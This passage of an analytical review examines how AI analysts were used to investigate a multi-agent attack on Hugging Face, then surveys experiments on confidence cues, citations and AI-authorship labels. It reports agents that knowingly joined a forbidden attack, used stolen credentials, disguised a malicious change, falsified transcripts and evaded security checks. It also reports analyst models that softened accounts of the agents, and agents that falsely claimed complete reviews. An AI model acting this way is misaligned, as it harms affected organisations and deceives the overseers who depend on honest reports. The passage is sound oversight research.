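If the model failed to list an entry in the first step, the second analyst would probably never see it, and the investigators would be unable to question it. False alarms were easier to deal with. The search for agents that considered warning a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Ten passages are few enough to read, but counting the cases the search missed would have meant reading many transcripts in which it had found nothing.

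The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches, including the latest one on how agents evaded automated security checks. For that topic, they used examples from an earlier search of fewer transcripts. Faster AI analysis would not have helped, because the investigators already had more of it than they had time to read.

### Errors that the investigators found late

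Wijk and colleagues expect that the AI analysts made errors that nobody caught, because they took some time to notice several others. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure for an early draft. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. A third looked for anything interesting in the transcripts, and many of its claims did not hold up when checked. An early search for deception also missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, apparently in small tests. A later search found this in at least 96 transcripts.

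These investigators read reports with both kinds of failure, since the faulty figure left out data and the comparison of datasets included unsupported statements. Neither would have looked odd, because a graph with missing data can still look normal, and two datasets that OpenAI had selected in different ways could easily have differed.

The material was also hard for people to understand. For two visits, the investigators thought a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third, they learned it was an agent's name. A reader who misunderstands the record that badly would struggle to catch an analyst's mistake, even when looking at the right page.

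The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written better calibrated accounts. Better prompts reduced these problems somewhat during the investigation. But a human team would have needed nine years, and the investigators think a similar study without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Albergotti describes the episode as a test of using AI to counter AI that "came up short". That is a fair comment on reliability, but without AI nearly all of the transcripts would have gone unread.

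METR had already found weaknesses of this kind. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, which studied the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse on problems that required strategic judgement or working out what an adversary was doing. Wijk and colleagues cite the May report as finding that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and say their own experience was similar.

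Reading the transcripts involved both sorts of work. Finding the agent that sent a particular message is tedious, but a person can check the answer in a minute. Deciding whether that agent meant to deceive someone requires a judgement about an adversary, and a person would have to read a long stretch of the transcript to check it.

### A charitable account that became more charitable

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In their main example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The AI analyst's write-up did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators considered the write-up substantially misleading, although they did not see any plainly false statements in it.

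They then had another AI analyst review the episode. It replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board" and, for all the agent knew, might also have had the code owner's approval. "The board" was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

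Each step probably seemed reasonable in the context of the transcript. The agents on the board treated one another's approval as a kind of authority, and they had rules for granting and vetoing actions. An analyst that read millions of words of their exchanges could describe them accurately and still leave out that none of the agents had any right to give permission.

For readers calibrating their trust, the second review is more worrying than the first account. A reader who saw only the two analysts' conclusions would have had a mild account and a review criticising it as too harsh, both from the same model. The investigators avoided being misled because they looked at what the agent had done and judged it themselves.

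Charitable readings can be right. In another case, an agent considered a method because it would look "less suspicious". An AI analyst argued that the agent was thinking of an automated check, not a person, which is plausible in context. The investigators print the analyst's objection in a footnote to the example. Readers can see that the interpretation is disputed but would need the transcript to settle it.

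The investigators don't know how much this tendency affected their overall impressions. They suspect that the AI analysts made the agents look less deceptive than they were, and perhaps also more impressive and better coordinated. The investigation found that agents rarely tried to deceive people and that together they achieved things no single agent could have. It may therefore understate the deception and overstate the joint achievements. One example can't show the size of either bias. Having people and AI analysts independently judge the same sample of episodes would give an estimate, but nobody appears to have done this.

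### The possibility that an analyst lied

The analysts might also have misled the investigators on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol was not neutral, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, which the investigators could not use. Agents running on Sol had worked with other agents on things they knew were forbidden. Wijk and colleagues add that reading the transcripts might have made the analysts more likely to think of cooperating with other agents.

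They did not notice any specific case of an analyst lying, but are not confident that they would have. How reassuring their failure to find a lie should be depends on how likely they were to find one. Suppose that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an analyst lied somewhere important, and that the investigators would have noticed such a lie one time in five. After learning that they noticed nothing, her estimate should be:

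(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.08

The probability of a lie falls only from 10% to 8%. If the investigators would have noticed four out of five such lies, it would fall to about 2%. Both starting figures are invented, but a weak search can't justify much reassurance whatever they are.

Using another company's model to analyse the evidence would have been one precaution, as it is whenever models assess their own family. The investigators do not make clear whether OpenAI would have allowed this. OpenAI did give them a version of Sol without its usual restrictions on cybersecurity topics, which they considered crucial for the work.

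### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. They looked for gaps using the message board, which was a separate record of what the agents did. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and asked an AI analyst to find the agent that wrote each one. If the analyst could not find the writer of a message, that agent's transcript was probably missing.

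After their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Fifteen of the 100 messages in the check concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the analyst could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, so it invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set.

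| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of all board activity |

On the final set, the analyst found the exact action that wrote 93 of 100 new messages. It matched six more to an agent without finding the action, and failed on one. (The appendix's table adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.) Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity because many have short gaps. With one failure in 100, the sample alone is consistent with up to about 5% of the messages coming from other agents, so "well over 95%" is a good estimate but not a guaranteed minimum.

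An AI analyst did the tracing, so it could have made mistakes here too. Its failures on the earlier set suggest that it tended to miss matches, which would make the final set look less complete than it was. False matches would make it look more complete. They are possible because a message's text also appears in the transcripts of agents that read it, so the analyst had to find the action that sent the message, not just its text. But a person can check a claimed match quickly, so tracing is much safer to delegate than judging motives.

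The check gives no information about agents that never used the board. OpenAI also found the larger set by searching for transcripts that mentioned the board, so an agent that communicated only by other means could be missing from both records. The investigators found some communication elsewhere and believe it was a small minority, but they base this on the transcripts they had.

### Reconstructing the times of events

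The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Without those, the investigators could not put the actions of different agents in order. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long:

t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

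Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them and k is the number of steps since t₁. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, 10:20, the method would put the tenth step at 10:05. If one of the first ten steps had taken 15 minutes, the estimate would be far off.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two. Over about 139,000 comparisons, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test mostly measured accuracy where other known times were close by, which made the estimates easier.

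The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The method had found times in the transcript for ten of them, and those times were right to within a few seconds. It had estimated the other ten, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. OpenAI's times came from outside the transcripts, and the AI analysts had no part in producing them. But such a small sample could easily have missed a rare large error, and the investigators warn that times near the start or end of a transcript, or far from any known time, may be off by hours.

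These results support the report's account of how the attack developed over several days, and its graphs of activity by the hour. They give weaker support to claims about which agent did something first. In one case, several agents seem to have made a discovery before the agent whose version spread, and the investigators say faulty timestamps may explain this.

Neither check tests what the agents were trying to do. Even with a complete set of transcripts and perfect times, the analysts could reach a wrong conclusion about motives if they chose unrepresentative passages or interpreted them too kindly. The figure of about 700 attackers is more certain than the conclusions about motives, but less certain than the facts the checks cover. It comes from one of the AI searches, which counted agents that did anything clearly instrumental to the attack, including looking for exposed passwords and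 keys. The methodology appendix gives no error rate for that search, so the exact number is uncertain, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part.

### How the published report shows its uncertainty

The investigators state on the third page that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents", and they explain the consequences before they answer OpenAI's questions in detail. When they report something they did not verify, they often write that an analysis agent "claimed" it. They also use footnotes to identify results from earlier visits that they did not repeat on the full set of transcripts.

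They handled quotations especially carefully. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report. They paraphrased the others in curly brackets and put angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have given "a false sense of precision". For the same reason, they merged two categories in a graph after finding that the AI classifier could not reliably distinguish them.

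This is much closer to matched wording than anything in the AI-written reports described so far. But nobody has tested whether readers use these signals, and there are many of them. A reader who sees "roughly", "we believe" and "we cannot rule out" on every page may stop noticing which doubts are serious.

Some warnings are also far from the claims they concern. A table in the main text lists 351 automated messages of a certain kind, with only a general pointer to the appendix. About forty pages later, the investigators write that they expect most of the 351 to be false positives, so a reader who looked only at the table would trust that count far too much. According to the captions under several graphs, times "may have some small error". That is fair for most of the data, but the warning about errors of several hours is in the appendix.

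Shorter versions leave out more. Greenblatt (2026) published a summary under the same title the next day. It reports that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and that the team "ran a sweep looking for this". It does not mention that an AI model did the sweep and tended to excuse the agents, or that the full report does not rule out stronger cases. Greenblatt was open about the problem. He links to the full report, and Albergotti quotes him semi-jokingly calling the project a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so much on AI. But someone who read only the summary would have no reason to trust the deception finding less than the others, even though it is one of the findings most exposed to the analysts' bias.

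### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR's July proposal for such investigations had included all three topics. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, under the proposal companies would log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

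OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on drafts. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms is not independent, because a company that can cut text and decide whether to invite the investigators back has influence over what they write, even if it never uses those powers. Some want people who investigate AI incidents to have the kind of editorial control that official air-accident investigators have. Others object mainly to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol. They argue that the method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring, which is when a reliable investigation would matter most.

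The investigators had anticipated part of this criticism in a footnote. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, they write, and they did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They admit that these concerns affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

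That statement should reassure readers about missing facts more than about tone. OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone as well as accuracy, and according to the footnote, the relationship had some effect. However, when the investigators wrote that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI chose to provide about a thousand more, which led to a longer and more detailed report.

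OpenAI's own report drew partly on this investigation, so it is not an independent check. The investigators in turn relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims, so agreement between the two documents may only mean that they share a source.

The wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI and the AI analysts' sympathy for the agents would both tend to soften the report's account of the agents' conduct. Readers can therefore trust its damaging findings, such as the finding that hundreds of agents joined an attack they knew to be out of bounds, more than its reassuring ones. The finding that agents rarely set out to deceive people may well be true, but it depends on searches by a model that had described a deceptive act without clearly calling it deceptive.

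## Cues that help readers check a report

Nobody has tested how readers respond to the warnings in the METR and Redwood investigators' report. Researchers have tested simpler cues, mainly confidence scores, coloured highlighting and links to sources, mostly on short answers to questions. A cue can help readers judge how far to believe a claim, even if they have only the report. It can also prompt them to check the claim, but they need access to the record to do so.

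### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number or label that shows how sure a system is of an answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effects of accurate and inaccurate confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered a puzzle alone, saw an AI system's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for half the puzzles, which was much better than the 26% or so that people working alone got right in a pilot.

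For eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. For seven the label was reversed, and for the other five it showed medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from people's first answers to their final ones when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it was reversed.

Much of the lost benefit seems to have come from people rejecting good advice. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched more often than not when correct advice had a high-confidence label, but stayed wrong far more often than they switched when it had a low-confidence label. Confident wrong advice also did harm, but the harm was limited because few participants had started with the right answer and most of those kept it. The risk is greater for an officer who remembers an arrest correctly, because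 a confident error could lead them to abandon a right answer.

Every participant saw labels that fitted the advice and labels that did not, all from the same system, so the study does not compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one. Of the 15 high and low labels, eight fitted the advice, which is barely better than chance, but people still followed them. Someone who used a well-calibrated tool for months might learn to use its scores better than these participants did, or might stop looking at them. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, which could account for some of the difference.

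Participants rated advice as more useful when its confidence label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the label fitted the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that chose labels to please users would therefore tend to overstate its tool's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which exaggerated confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, but they warn against relying on this when the stakes are high.

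### Highlighting or hiding doubtful passages

Highlighting shows the reader which words to doubt, so it seems better suited to a report than one score for the whole text. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral tested highlighting as part of an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine public issues, such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate and trustworthy the answers were.

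Highlighting lowered trust, and it did so more when only the doubtful phrases were coloured than when the confident ones were coloured too. According to the paper's abstract, showing the AI's confidence lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but the experiment can't establish this because no version highlighted only the confident phrases. Participants who saw highlighting also clicked on fewer results and spent less time on them than those who saw plain AI answers. The study did not measure whether participants doubted the right claims.

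Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, did measure this, and compared highlighting doubtful text with removing it. They recruited 148 fellow IBM employees. Each participant read four ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page.

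| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia page | Trust in the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Participants judged statements significantly more accurately when the doubtful parts were left out or made vague than when they were highlighted. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful text also calibrates trust better than showing the plain answer, but the difference in correct judgements was not significant. Highlighting did no better than the plain answer and may have done worse. People who saw highlighting opened Wikipedia less often, which could mean they relied on it instead of checking, but this difference could also be due to chance.

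The experiment favoured hiding because human annotators had already identified the false facts. Once those were gone, a participant could do well by rejecting any statement she couldn't find in the text. A real tool would make mistakes. For example, deleting everything that Yang and colleagues' detector flagged in coding agents' reports would have removed 42 supported claims along with the unsupported ones.

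Hiding a doubtful claim also replaces a possible false statement with a possible omission, which is harder for a reader to question. The version with text removed marked each gap with dots in brackets, but the vague version didn't show where detail had been lost. In the researchers' example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". In an incident report, "the attacker copied the customer database" might become "the attacker accessed some data", which is less likely to be wrong but tells a manager little and gives an investigator almost nothing to check. Do and Geyer say that their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human checking, so they wouldn't cover many incident reports. They suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by hovering over it, which seems a sensible compromise.

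Earlier studies of highlighting had mixed results. Do and Geyer cite a 2024 study by Do and colleagues in which highlighting made answers easier to check and raised trust, and readers preferred a version that coloured every phrase according to its score. They also cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which some programmers did not understand why an AI system would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. In the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, highlighting was one of three techniques meant to make people think harder about a draft. The techniques improved the finished text overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented material, even though participants had the source document.

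### Citations and links to the record

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also make the claim look better supported than it is. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given random ones taken from other people's questions.

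Answers with citations got higher ratings, but five citations were no better than one. The abstract reports that even random citations raised trust. The main text supports this less strongly, because random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. It compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked, and the difference was not significant.

Li and Aral provide stronger evidence on bad citations. In their experiment, references raised trust, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. The references also encouraged people to click and spend more time on the results, but evidently this didn't make them trust answers with bad references less.

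Clickable sources worked better in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where they made the 308 participants rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. These participants had to answer factual questions correctly, which gave them a reason to use the sources, whereas Li and Aral's participants only had to rate answers and say whether they would share them. The sources also came from working AI search tools and often contained relevant information. Citations seem to help when a reader needs the right answer and the source can supply it.

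Many readers never check citations. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. That figure overstates how often they read a source, because moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. People who checked trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. In a study by Do and Geyer, participants opened the reference for 37% to 60% of biographies, depending on the version. They were playing journalists whose reputation depended on getting the facts right, and each biography came with a statement to verify.

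Hedged wording may prompt readers to check sources more often. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. The pilot had only six participants, and its results are hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly all of the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with matching sources, although they should have had little way to tell them apart.

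None of these experiments tested links from a sentence to the log line or moment of footage behind it, which would be the most useful kind in an incident report. Such links should make checking much quicker than a citation to a hundred thousand pages of logs, where an investigator could spend a day looking for the right line.

A precise link can still mislead readers who only confirm that the passage exists. A link to the health check behind the coding agent's "deployed and healthy" report could have misled them in this way. A tool could help by showing the surrounding lines and highlighting the details that must match, such as the version, time and machine name. But it could not link to evidence for something the report never mentions.

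Readers who have no record to check a report against can still look for contradictions within it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so a consistent explanation was little reassurance that the answer was right. The researchers used naturally occurring contradictions instead of adding them to otherwise identical texts, so other differences between the explanations may have contributed to the lower reliance.

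### Planted errors

An organisation can also test whether readers are checking a report. Draft One does this by including absurd sentences that officers have to remove. An officer can spot nonsense without opening the footage, so Jotwell's review of Ferguson's article overstates the test's effect when it says this "ensures officers check the story that the machine writes".

Removing an absurd sentence is good evidence that the officer read the draft but poor evidence that she checked it. Imagine a department where half of the officers compare drafts with the footage and half only skim them. Officers who compare remove 99% of absurd sentences, and officers who skim remove 90%. If an officer removes one, the chance that she compares her drafts with the footage is:

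(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52

The test has barely changed the department's estimate. If she misses the sentence, the chance that she compares falls to about 9%, so the test helps find people who don't read. Among those who do read, a plausible error would better distinguish officers who compare from officers who skim. If the first group catches 70% of plausible errors and the second catches 10%, catching one raises the chance that an officer compares from 50% to 88%. These rates are made up, but the known cases suggest a large gap of this kind. The officer in Utah caught the frog, while officers in the Carnegie Mellon exercise missed the invented knife.

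Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations secretly add realistic mistakes to an AI system's output and see whether users reject them. Companies test their staff in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails. The mistakes "cannot be too obvious", and if it is unclear how serious an error has to be to matter, the researchers suggest planting several of varying severity.

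A model can write the planted errors itself. Researchers told GPT-4o mini to give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question, and it attributed an abnormal heart sound to the wrong heart condition with a short, believable explanation. In their main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted error. If a doctor tried to send one of these drafts, the system would block it and warn her.

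At that rate, a police officer who writes 200 reports a year would face one drill every five years, too few to judge her by. A force with 500 such officers would run about 100 drills a year, enough to estimate the force's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, but not to identify careless officers.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If officers catch six of ten planted errors and correct 12 real ones in the same drafts, and the two kinds are equally hard to find, the number of real errors was probably about:

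12 / 0.6 = 20

About eight real errors would therefore still be in the reports. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the planted errors were absurd and the officers caught all ten, the same method would suggest that no real errors remained.

An officer who rejected every claim would pass every drill, so an organisation should also count how often people reject true claims. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious or too distrustful of AI, or lead them to use unmonitored AI tools instead. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in training.

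In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, false information in a report impaired people's memory of the incident. An error planted in a police report might therefore affect the officer's later testimony, even if the software removed it. Running drills on old cases that the officer was not involved in would avoid this, but the drills would be somewhat less realistic.

Hunter and colleagues argue that drills should become standard practice but did not test them. They sketch a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce overreliance and whether they make people reject good advice. It is too early to recommend drills as standard without such results.

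### How many claims to check

A reader with access to the record can check some of a report's claims herself. If 5% of claims are wrong and she picks 20 at random, the chance that she finds at least one error is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

She would have to check 59 claims to have a 95% chance. The numbers vary greatly with the error rate.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 20 claims | Claims needed for a 95% chance |
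|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

These figures assume a very large pool of claims. If a report has 100 claims and five are wrong, a reader who samples 20 has a 68% chance of finding an error and would need to sample 45 for a 95% chance. Readers can check every claim in a very short report, such as a coding agent's closing report, instead of sampling.

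If the reader checks 20 claims and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a report with that error rate would pass such a check one time in twenty. The table also assumes that she recognises every error she looks at, but she might miss some, such as a number copied from the wrong experiment. If she recognises only 70% of errors, her chance of finding one among 20 claims at a 5% error rate falls from 64% to 51%, and she needs to check 85 claims instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding one.

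Random checks are good for estimating how reliable a report is but inefficient for finding its worst errors. A reasonable approach is to check every claim that could change the decision, then spend the remaining time on a random sample of the rest. Confidence scores and highlighting could help readers choose further claims to check, but a reader who checked only the flagged claims would never find out how often the unflagged ones were wrong.

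### Sampling the record to find omissions

To find omissions in a report, a reader has to start from the record, because checking every claim in the report would not reveal them. She can pick stretches of footage or sections of a log at random, decide what in them matters, and see whether the report includes it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did something similar when they drew messages from the agents' message board to find out which transcripts were missing.

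Random sampling is a weak way to find a single omission. Take an hour of footage divided into 120 half-minute stretches, in one of which the suspect asks for a doctor. If the report leaves out the request and a supervisor watches 20 stretches at random, the chance that she sees it is:

20 / 120 ≈ 0.17

She would have to watch 114 of the 120 to have a 95% chance, so she might as well watch the whole hour. Sampling works better for a department that wants to know how often its reports leave out something important. It could choose a random set of incidents and have someone watch all the footage from each before reading the report, because reading the report first would make it easier to overlook what it had left out.

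For a single report, a targeted search is more practical. A supervisor could search the transcript for words such as "doctor", "hurt" and "lawyer", or check the report against a list of facts that every arrest report must include. This would catch the request for a doctor in seconds if the transcription was accurate. It would miss anything nobody said aloud and any kind of omission the list didn't cover.

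### How a model could write a report that is easier to check

A report could keep what the record contains separate from what the model inferred, and state what the model did not examine. A typical sentence might read, "The attacker got in through the backup account at 02:14 and did not copy any customer data." A version that is easier to check might read:

- **Observed:** The server log records a login to the backup account at 02:14, from an address the company does not recognise.
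- **Inferred:** The attacker made this login. The account's owner has not confirmed whether it was hers.
- **Not checked:** The database logs, which would show whether anyone copied customer data.

A manager who read the original sentence would probably tell customers that their data was safe. The longer version shows her that nobody has looked and whom she can ask. It also gives an investigator a specific log line to verify and an inference to challenge. Because it takes more words, it makes most sense for the few claims on which a decision depends.

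But the labels could be wrong. A model that mistakes an inference for an observation would put it under "Observed", where readers would be less likely to question it. Statements about coverage are no more reliable, since agents in Smyth and colleagues' experiment often falsely claimed to have reviewed everything. Software could instead generate the coverage statement by listing the files that reached the model, though the list would not show whether the model had understood them.

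None of the experiments on scores, highlighting or citations tested this format. Steyvers and colleagues' results on matched wording give some reason to expect that readers would respond to the labels, but their participants judged short answers. A direct test could give managers the same incident report in both formats and ask how confident they were in each claim and what they would do next. The report would include some false inferences and one unexamined log. The test should also include a version with wrong labels, because Fregosi and colleagues' participants followed labels that were wrong nearly half the time.

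## Telling readers that AI wrote the report

Disclosure concerns who wrote a claim, whereas a label such as "Observed" describes the evidence for it. People use the word "disclosure" for three practices. An organisation can label a whole report as written with AI, mark which passages the AI wrote, or keep the AI's first draft and a log of who used the tool, so that others can compare the draft with the finished report.

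Labels, marked passages and saved drafts give readers different information, as an example from medicine shows. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes testimony about an HIV-positive patient who had mentioned pine needles in the yard. An AI tool's notes called the patient an intravenous drug user. The next doctor would learn from a label on the notes that AI had helped write them, but would have no reason to doubt that sentence more than the others. Marked passages would show her that AI wrote the sentence, and a saved draft would show whether anyone had edited it. She would still need to check the recording or ask the patient to find out that it was false.

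### Labels on articles and chatbots

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes an experiment from mid-2024. In it, 3,861 randomly chosen British adults saw an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

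The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and readers' interest in learning more about basic income by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation. Support for basic income probably depends more on people's politics than on one article, so it is not a sensitive test of whether they believed the article.

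About half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The label did less damage among them, although the researchers had expected it to do more. Their figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The penalty may therefore have shrunk since 2024, as more people have become familiar with these tools.

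*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger wording. In its experiment, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified, a form of sycophancy (the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with people). Some participants saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The table gives the effect of each banner in standard deviations.

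| Measure | "AI, not human" | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings significantly lowered trust and perceived objectivity, but not people's belief that they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of an AI system without reducing its influence on them.

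The effects on objectivity (−0.11) and on belief that one was in the right (−0.09) were nearly the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For belief that one was in the right, the 95% ranges for the two warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by that standard. The safest reading is that any effect on people's judgement was small.

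These participants also knew the events first-hand and had a personal interest in hearing that they were right. An officer reading a draft that makes her own arrest look justified is in a similar position, but a manager reading about a break-in usually isn't.

### Disclaimers, advance warnings and corrections

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compares a general disclaimer with two more demanding remedies. In its first experiment, some of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, while a control group read about a retiring radio host. Everyone then rated claims such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society.

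The article shifted people's answers by about 0.64 standard deviations (calculated, like the figures below, from the published test statistics). It had much the same influence whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human, "Alex Kennedy". Adding ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information made no significant difference. Other participants first read a passage about bias and fabrication in AI-generated text. They trusted such text less in general, but the article influenced them about as much as it did everyone else.

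The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. The advance warning was longer this time and mentioned both kinds of invention. Other participants read a correction afterward that described the article's evidence as largely incorrect and gave some criticisms of the theory.

| What participants read besides the article | Influence that remained (standard deviations) |
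|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Advance warning | 0.60 |
| Later correction | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The correction significantly reduced the article's influence, while the advance warning did not reduce it significantly. But the difference between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so the experiment does not show that correcting works better than warning. Spearing and colleagues write that combining the two eliminated the influence, but the remaining effect of 0.20 standard deviations is compatible both with no influence and with an influence of almost half a standard deviation.

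Unlike a disclaimer, which anyone can attach without reading the report, a correction requires someone to find out what is wrong. A department that discovers an error in a report it has already sent out should therefore tell each recipient which claim was false. A reminder that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be an adequate substitute.

### Why a general label can't show which claims are false

Suppose a label makes a reader ten percentage points less confident in every claim. With t as her confidence in a true claim and f as her confidence in a false one:

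P(t − 10 > f − 10) = P(t > f)

Even if a label saying that AI wrote the report halves a reader's confidence in every claim, she still ranks the claims in the same order, so her AUC, the measure of discrimination, stays the same.

Labeling a report as AI-written can improve or worsen a reader's calibration. Suppose she starts out 95% confident in each claim and the label lowers that to 85%. If 80% of the claims are true, her overtrust falls from 15 percentage points to 5. If the same label is on a report from a better tool, which gets 99% of its claims right, her excess doubt rises from 4 points to 14.

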